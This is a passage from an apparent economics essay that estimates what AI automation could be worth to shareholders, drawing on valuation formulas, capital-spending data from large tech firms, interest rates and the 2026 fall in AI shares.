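Manufacturers can't make more land, however, so landowners may profit from automation for longer than chip makers do. Trammell and Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 5% of world income now goes to the owners of natural resources. They expect that share to stay low for a long time but to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. They add that the owners of a new technology rarely get most of the value it creates. Railways, for example, benefited the people who traded goods more than those who owned the trains.

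Governments can raise the capture share with licensing rules that keep new AI companies out of the market, or lower it with price controls. Trammell and Patel mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. Regulators would then largely decide how much profit those companies made.

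*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes illustrative levies of 15% on income from robots and 10% on AI revenue. Firms find it harder to move revenue abroad than profit, but firms that make little or no profit must also pay a levy on revenue. If firms couldn't raise prices, a 10% levy on the customer payments in the first table would take about a third of profits at a capture share of 5% and about a sixth at 20%.

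### When growth reaches the discount rate

Small changes in r − g have large effects on share values. GMT8 Press' *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* reports a Goldman Sachs calculation that lowering expected long-run growth by one percentage point would cut the value of the large American firms in the S&P 500 by about 15%. The formula gives a similar result, since raising r − g from 5% to 6% lowers the value by 17%.

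The formula stops working when growth gets close to r. With r at 8%, growth of 3% makes the firms worth 20 times their yearly profit, and growth of 7.9% makes them worth 1,000 times. At 8% growth, each future payment is worth as much today as the one before, so the sum is infinite. Above 8%, the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Several models of full automation predict growth well above 8%.

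Growth that fast can't continue forever, but even a decade of it makes a large difference to the valuation. If profits grew by 30% a year for ten years and 3% a year after that, they would be worth about 126 times the first year's profit at a constant r of 8%.

However, r probably wouldn't stay at 8%. People who expect to be ten times richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise before anyone will lend. Economists usually write this as

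r = ρ + g ÷ ψ

Here r is the interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, the return people would require to put off spending if they didn't expect to get richer. ψ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ψ is 0.5, raising the interest rate by one percentage point leads people to choose consumption growth that is half a point higher.

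With no growth, r equals ρ. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts ρ at perhaps 3% to 5% a year. The next table shows what firms would be worth as a multiple of their yearly profit, assuming that ρ is 5% and that profits grow as fast as consumption.

| Growth | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| 10% | 7 | 20 | 60 |
| 30% | 3 | 20 | no finite value |

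When ψ is 1, r rises by exactly as much as g, so r − g stays equal to ρ. Faster growth makes future profits larger, but investors discount them more heavily, so firms are worth 20 times their profit at any growth rate. When ψ is below 1, faster growth lowers share prices relative to profits. Economists' estimates of ψ lie on both sides of 1, so it isn't clear whether faster growth would raise or lower the ratio of share prices to profits. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% under full automation. They think total stock market dividends would rise, but share prices might fall.

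AI could still raise share prices today if ψ is 1, because it could move income from workers to shareholders. Suppose profits equal 10% of consumption now and 30% starting 20 years from now. With ρ at 5%, shares are worth about 75% more today than if profits stayed at 10% of consumption, whether the economy grows by 2% a year or 30%.

These results apply to the whole market, whose profits can't outgrow the economy for ever. A single company's profits can grow much faster than consumption for years, so its shares can gain from a boom even if the whole market doesn't. The formula also leaves out the extra return investors want for taking risks, which makes r higher for shares than for safe loans.

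### What the machines cost

Another way to value firms in a fully automated economy is to add up what it would cost to replace their machines, because under full competition the firms are worth that amount. Suppose a firm's robots cost $1 million but its shares are worth $3 million. Rivals could buy the same robots for $1 million and own a business worth $3 million, so they would keep buying until the price of robot work fell and the extra $2 million was gone. If the shares were worth less than $1 million, firms would stop replacing robots until robot work became scarce enough for its price to rise.

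Competition would also push the price of work down to the cost of owning and running a machine. Albrecht divides the cost of ownership into wear, obsolescence (the value a machine loses when a better model comes out), and the return investors could earn elsewhere. He thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year to wear and obsolescence. With a 3% return, a machine would have to earn 33% of its price each year to cover the cost of ownership.

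The $30,000 robot in Binder's calculation costs about $9,900 a year, or $1.13 an hour if it works around the clock, plus electricity and repairs. Binder compared it with people paid $30 an hour. While robots are scarce, their owners could charge close to $30 an hour and make enormous profits. Once manufacturers have built enough robots, most of the difference between $30 and the robot's hourly cost goes to customers.

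This method is consistent with the valuation formula. Suppose the machines that do the $60 trillion of work cost $15 trillion to build. Under full competition, the firms that own them are worth $15 trillion. If r − g is 5%, that value implies profits of $0.75 trillion a year, or 1.4% of the $54 trillion saving. If the firms instead captured 20% of the saving, they would be worth $216 trillion, more than 14 times what their machines cost.

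Competitive firms could still be worth $150 trillion in total if the economy kept building machines until it had ten times as many. But investors would have paid $135 trillion for the additional machines, so little of the increase would be a gain to anyone.

How many machines the economy would build is disputed. Trammell and Patel argue that once labour is no longer a bottleneck, robots will stay useful as they multiply, and nearly all income will go to their owners. Albrecht replies that investors stop adding machines when the next one would earn less than it costs to own. If that cost is 33% a year, they might stop when capital receives 70% or 80% of income. His objection is strongest while machines become obsolete quickly, but that usually happens because new machines are much better or cheaper, which makes it worthwhile to build more of them.

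Replacement cost is less useful for things that competitors can't reproduce, such as land and patents. A laboratory's best model is an intermediate case, because a rival can train a similar one at a cost that drops every year. *Over 400% of GDP* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a McKinsey Global Institute finding that American companies' shares were worth 2.4 times corporate net assets in 2025. If competition removed the whole gap between the two, share values would fall by 58%. Some of that gap probably reflects research, software and brands that balance sheets leave out, which rivals would also have to pay to reproduce.

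### Counting the same profit twice

Analysts can easily count the same profit several times. Suppose a law firm saves $100 by using AI and pays an AI laboratory $40 for it. The laboratory spends $25 of that on computing, and the data centre spends $15 of the $25 on chips that cost $5 to make. The law firm or its clients keep $60, the laboratory $15, the data centre $10 and the chip maker $10. These amounts and the $5 cost of making the chips add up to $100. An analyst who added the three AI companies' revenues ($40, $25 and $15) to the law firm's saving would get $180.

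Investors make a similar mistake if the buyers of each company's shares expect that company to win most of the profit. Analysts at Goldman Sachs call this the "fallacy of aggregation", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*. They worry that chip designers, model builders and the large cloud companies could each have a plausible share price even though together they can't earn enough to justify all the prices.

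Companies that own shares in one another add to the problem. David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, found that American companies' earnings for the second quarter of 2026 included $150 billion of unrealised gains at two large technology companies. Earnings per share were 50% higher than a year earlier, but growth was closer to 20% without those gains. If the gains came from stakes in AI laboratories, as seems likely, adding the laboratories' market value to that of their corporate shareholders counts part of the laboratories' value twice.

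### Who would own the shares

Even a correct total for all future companies would overstate today's shareholders' gains, because some of those companies don't exist yet. Trammell and Patel expect start-ups built around AI, including ones not yet founded, to benefit more than existing firms. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, partly by taking customers from older ones. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

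Existing companies also sell new shares to pay for expansion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and Tully expected its public offering to bring in another $100 billion. Suppose all companies together are worth $300 trillion in twenty years. If firms founded in the meantime make up 40% of that, and buyers of new shares in older firms own another 20%, today's shareholders and their heirs own the remaining $120 trillion.

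Most households would receive very little of any gain. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, the next 9% hold 39%, the next 40% hold 6%, and the bottom half hold 1%. If a rise of $10 trillion were split in the same proportions, the average household in the top 1% would gain about $4 million, and the average household in the bottom half about $1,500. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary house.

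Trammell and Patel think inequality would then keep growing, because rich people save more and have access to better investments. As in Restrepo's model, adding machines would no longer raise wages. They recommend a progressive tax on capital and think countries would have to coordinate it, because investors can put new money wherever taxes are lowest. A low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as an otherwise identical high-tax one after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or after one year if it earns 100%.

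Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers while wages still matter. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 20% tax means that machines must earn 5% before anyone will build them. Firms then build fewer machines and pay lower wages, but savers still get their 4%. This is a good objection to taxing the ordinary return on machines, but a weaker one to taxing profits from monopoly or scarce land. Most of those profits would remain even if firms built no more machines, so taxing them would lower share prices instead of wages.

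### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published the best-known estimate of what AI is worth to companies in October 2025. They put the present value of the extra capital income that AI will create in the United States at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Edwards (2025) reported in *Don't fear the AI bubble*.

According to Quartz's *Goldman Sachs says the AI gold rush has barely begun*, Goldman Sachs assumed that full adoption of generative AI would take ten years and raise American labour productivity by 15%, or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Quartz also gives the long-term gain to the American economy as $20 trillion. If that is a present value, like the $8 trillion, then 40% of the gain goes to the owners of capital. investingLive (2025), however, describes the $8 trillion as income over the next 10 to 15 years.

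A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A 15% gain in a $30 trillion economy is $4.5 trillion a year, and 40% of that is $1.8 trillion. If this income builds up evenly over ten years and ends after the fifteenth, it is worth about $9 trillion at a discount rate of 8%. If it never ended, it would be worth about $16 trillion, before subtracting what firms would have to invest to earn it. How long the profits last therefore explains much of the range.

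Goldman Sachs's analysts then compared their estimate with the rise in AI-related companies' stock market value. By November 2025, these companies had gained more than $19 trillion in value since the release of ChatGPT three years earlier. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs's *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) put the gain at about $27 trillion and the estimate at about $9 trillion, which was up about $1 trillion from November.

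The comparison isn't exact, because the large cloud companies have other businesses that may explain part of their rise in market value. But by November 2025, chip companies and private model makers, whose gains depend more directly on AI, had together added more than $8 trillion in value. The analysts wrote that closing the gap takes "increasingly optimistic assumptions", and that the most credible ones involve AI companies keeping an unusually large share of the economic gains from AI.

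They also warned that the investment boom produces many of the profits behind current share prices. A chip maker earns money when a customer builds a data centre, even if the data centre later earns nothing. Goldman Sachs expects cumulative investment in AI to reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, and its *Tracking Trillions* mentions forecasts of another $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years. The total would still be well below $27 trillion, so the cost of their equipment alone can't justify AI companies' gains. The companies also need lasting profits from something that competitors can't copy.

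The $8 trillion estimate doesn't cover full automation. *Is the market overestimating AI?* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the calculation assumes AI doesn't permanently displace workers and that profits keep a stable share of the economy, so they rise by about 15%, in line with output. investingLive (2025) adds that the estimate leaves out AGI, new sources of profit, and profits from other countries.

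In the small economy that produces 100 a year, Goldman Sachs's assumptions would raise capital's income from 40 to 46. If full automation raised output to 1,000 and capital received 90% of it, capital's income would be 900. Share values might not rise in proportion, because r could rise too and much of the income would go to replacing machines and building more.

### Compared with all American companies

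On 10 August 2026, Kelly calculated that all American corporate equity, including equity in private companies, was worth more than 400% of GDP. The figure was 244% just before the pandemic, 204% at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, and 74% before the crash of 1987.

In a $30 trillion economy, 400% of GDP is $120 trillion. If r − g is 5%, firms that automated all the world's current work and captured 20% of the savings would be worth 1.8 times that amount, before tax. If they captured 5%, they would be worth less than half of what American companies are worth today.

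## What share prices, investment and interest rates imply

Goldman Sachs estimated what AI would earn for companies and compared the result with share prices. One can also work backwards: take what investors pay or what firms spend as given, and calculate how much automation they must expect. For shares, the valuation formula becomes

expected growth = required return − dividends ÷ price

If investors require a return of 8% a year and a share pays 3% of its price in dividends, they must expect dividends to grow by 5% a year. Unlike most people who answer surveys, investors lose money if they are wrong. But nobody can observe the return investors require, so any error in estimating it leads to an error in estimating the growth they expect.

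### What five companies spend

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. These are the totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, in billions of dollars:

| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
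| 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

None of the companies had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and recent trends. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that at the end of October the four companies other than Oracle expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about $40 billion more than the table assumes for them. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that they spent $31 billion a year a decade ago.

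According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the level of this spending is hard to interpret because it includes investment unrelated to AI and because the companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them.

### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even. They use an annual return of 15% for AI investments and assume that equipment loses 25% of its value each year, so a $1 billion data centre has to bring in $400 million a year after running costs to cover both. If firms spend much more than before and still expect to break even, they must expect each dollar of equipment to produce more than it would have at the old level of productivity.

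In symbols, the AI sector's output Y depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Firms add capital until the output from one more dollar of it equals the required return r plus depreciation δ:

(1/3) × (z ÷ K)^(2/3) = r + δ

If the interest rate (r) and the depreciation rate (δ) stay the same, the ratio of productivity to capital (z ÷ K) must too. So if productivity rises by a factor of m, firms want m times as much capital.

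Spending of $155 billion a year, when it only replaces worn-out equipment, maintains a capital stock of 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the firms then have to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it by a factor of m, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

The table's figures for those four years add up to $2,452 billion, which gives

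m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

With Fitzgerald's higher figures, m is still 2.7. The depreciation rate matters more, since m is 2.2 at 15% a year. The timing of the spending also matters, because the formula treats the whole expansion as happening in the first year. Adding up the spending year by year, with 25% depreciation, gives a capital stock at the end of 2027 about 3.5 times its old level. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending implies a larger rise in productivity.

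### Extra output by 2030

The AI sector produced about 3.1% of American output before the boom, so if it grows to 2.7 times its size, it adds 3.1% × 1.7, or roughly 5%, to GDP. Wachter and Wachter get higher figures by assuming a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029, and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI productivity compared with before | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
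|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the 5.4% follows from what the companies are spending. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance of a jump because it represents maximum uncertainty, so the other two rows reflect that assumption rather than what firms believe. A gain of 5.4% lies between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, in both of which people still do most work without AI.

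The spending is also far lower than the forecasts of some AI executives imply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has forecast millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter represent this as 300 million additional workers each producing $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the AI sector's output after 2027 in their model.

This doesn't prove that the companies reject such forecasts, because they may want to spend more than suppliers can deliver. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

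### Rivalry and mistakes

Firms may also spend more than the expected productivity gain justifies because they are racing each other. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $300 billion that only one can win, and each believes it has a 40% chance. Each expects to gain $120 billion, so it is willing to spend $100 billion. Together they spend $500 billion on a $300 billion market, because their estimated chances add up to 200% when only one of them can win.

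*Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that "there will be overbuild" and that "everybody's going to race". Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) adds that heavy spending can protect a company's position without creating any value for investors. For example, a search engine that would lose its users without AI may have to invest in it even if profits never rise above their current level.

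Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company as if that company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This shows that each company's spending implies high expectations, but not that those expectations are compatible with one another. Wachter and Wachter accept that GDP would grow less if some of the companies failed.

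The companies could also be wrong, as the firms that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s were. Overbuilding would hurt shareholders, but it wouldn't show that AI can't do much work, because investors can lose money on a useful technology. American railways abandoned about 63% of their track, most of it decades after the construction boom, and income per person nearly tripled during the railway era.

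Finally, the companies' spending partly reflects their customers' expectations. Amazon is building capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to use. If the laboratories' revenue falls short, Amazon's investment will have depended on their forecasts as much as its own.

### The interest-rate test

Interest rates could reflect the expectations of a much wider group of savers. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expecting AI to cause very fast growth or human extinction should raise long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer, as the formula linking growth and interest rates implies, and even less if they expect to be dead. In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, so either transformative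 AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the test is. Suppose a bond pays $1 in T years, and there is a probability p that the dollar will then be worth almost nothing to the lender, because everyone is extremely rich or nobody is alive. The lender will pay only 1 − p times as much for the bond today, which raises its yearly return by

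extra return = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

| Probability | Extra return on a 10-year bond | Extra return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

In the case of fast growth, these figures are upper limits, because a dollar is still worth something to a rich person. If there were a 50% chance that in ten years people would be three times as rich as they would otherwise be, and a dollar were then worth a third as much to them, the annual return over those ten years would rise by about 4 percentage points.

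In early December 2026, American 10-year inflation-protected bonds paid a real return of 2.95%, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). In May, the 30-year equivalent paid 2.7%. These rates are high by recent standards. The 2.65% at a September auction was already the highest for the 10-year bonds since 2008, according to *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (金融界, 2026). Chinn (2026) finds in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year rates between February and September was in real rates rather than expected inflation.

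Rates have therefore moved as Chow and colleagues would predict if more people expected transformative AI, but there are other explanations. The AI-written report from 金融界 mentions American tariffs, the conflict with Iran, and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Some of that borrowing pays for data centres, so AI could be raising interest rates because companies need money to build, even if savers don't expect to become much richer.

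If expectations about AI accounted for one full percentage point of the 10-year interest rate, the formula would give a probability of about 10% that money will be nearly worthless to lenders in ten years. Current rates are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth or extinction is almost certain within a decade, but they are compatible with a substantial chance, though below 50%, of either over 30 years.

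Rates might also stay low even if savers expected fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 20 years has a good reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

Uncertainty also weakens the link between expected growth and interest rates. In one version of Wachter and Wachter's model, AI dominates the economy and there is a 4% chance each year of a large jump in consumption. This raises expected growth by about 3.7 percentage points a year. If people are fairly averse to risk, however, it raises the safe interest rate by only half a point, because they want safe bonds in case the jump never comes.

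### AI shares as insurance

People who expect AI to take their wages also have a reason to save, and they may prefer to save by buying AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that this could make AI shares expensive even if investors don't expect especially large profits. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI might pay extra for shares that would rise if she lost it, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

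In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of an event that raises total consumption by 50%. The event also halves the typical investor's share of consumption, so the investor consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by 20%. The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends, assuming no risk of extinction.

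| Yearly chance of the event | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Some of the difference comes from the faster growth of AI dividends. The effect of insurance can be separated out by assuming that the event leaves the investor's own consumption unchanged. With a 1% chance and the same dividends, Chen's equations then give AI shares a price of about 12 times dividends instead of 26.5. More than half of the price would therefore be payment for insurance, and an analyst who read all of it as expected profit would greatly overestimate how much automation investors expect. A credible government promise to compensate people who lost their jobs would lower the price without changing AI companies' profits.

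If a fifth of these events ended in extinction, the price would fall from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance in those cases.

AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen says in the preface that one proposition is incorrect as written, but that proposition concerns decisions to block AI development, not share prices.

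Wachter and Wachter's model implies the opposite. In it, AI makes the typical investor richer, so AI shares pay most when investors least need the money. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding them, which lowers the shares' price relative to expected profits. Which model is right depends on whether the people who set share prices would gain or lose from automation. The richest 1% of households, who own most of the shares, would probably gain. Chen's argument is more convincing for people who depend on wages and save through a pension fund.

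The argument also assumes that investors can't buy most of the private capital that would gain from automation. This is somewhat less true now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but OpenAI is still private, and nobody can buy shares in companies that don't exist yet.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply between October and December 2026. Two of the worst days were:

| | 5 November | 4 December |
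|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −7.8% |

According to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), the first fall came after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, and it left the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record. The chip makers AMD and Micron lost more than 17% that day (Radar Digital, *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff*, 2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links the December fall to news that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target. Nvidia was also late with its quarterly financial report.

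Such a fall changes the implied forecast more in some models than in others. Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate how likely further jumps in AI productivity are after 2030. In May, the S&P 500's yearly dividends were 1.06% of its price. Investors who required a return of about 8% must therefore have expected dividends to grow by about 7% a year. If each jump multiplies productivity by 2.7, that growth requires a 4.1% chance of a jump each year, or about one jump every 25 years. If prices fell by 12% and dividends stayed the same, the yearly chance would drop only to 4.0%.

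The estimate also treats the dividends of all large American companies as if they grew at the same rate as the AI sector, and it leaves out the money that companies return by buying back their own shares. If buybacks were as large as dividends, the yearly chance would be 3.5%, so including them would change the estimate more than the fall in prices does.

You can't tell from an AI company's share price alone how likely investors think it is that AI will take over most paid work, because the price also depends on what they expect the shares to be worth if it does. Suppose the shares will be worth $400 if AI takes over most paid work and $50 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest and risk, a price of $100 implies a 1 in 7 chance that it will. If the price falls by a quarter, to $75, the implied chance halves to 1 in 14. But the same fall could also mean that investors still see a 1 in 7 chance and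 now expect the shares to be worth only $225 if it happens, perhaps because competition will be stronger.

Interest rates make the change even harder to interpret. The real return on 10-year bonds was 2.63% on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), and 2.95% a month later. If investors thought this increase was permanent and didn't change their growth forecasts, the price of a share with a 1.06% dividend yield should have fallen by 23%. But on 4 December the Nasdaq was only about 0.5% lower than on 5 November. Taken literally, the formula implies that investors became more optimistic about growth during a month of mostly bad news for AI companies. More likely, they expect rates to fall again.

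Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record on 4 December, while the index of chip companies fell 6.4%, the Chinese news site 每经网 reported. Investors may have decided that Anthropic would win customers from OpenAI, in which case the price moves would be weak evidence about how much work AI will do in total. OpenAI has no public share price, so bad news about it lowered the share prices of its suppliers and partners.

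Lower share prices could also reduce investment, because the large companies can no longer easily pay for it themselves. Fitzgerald reports that the cash left after capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. If the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table held 2027 spending at the 2026 level instead of raising it to $1,090 billion, the implied rise in AI productivity would be 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and the extra GDP would be about 4% instead of 5%.
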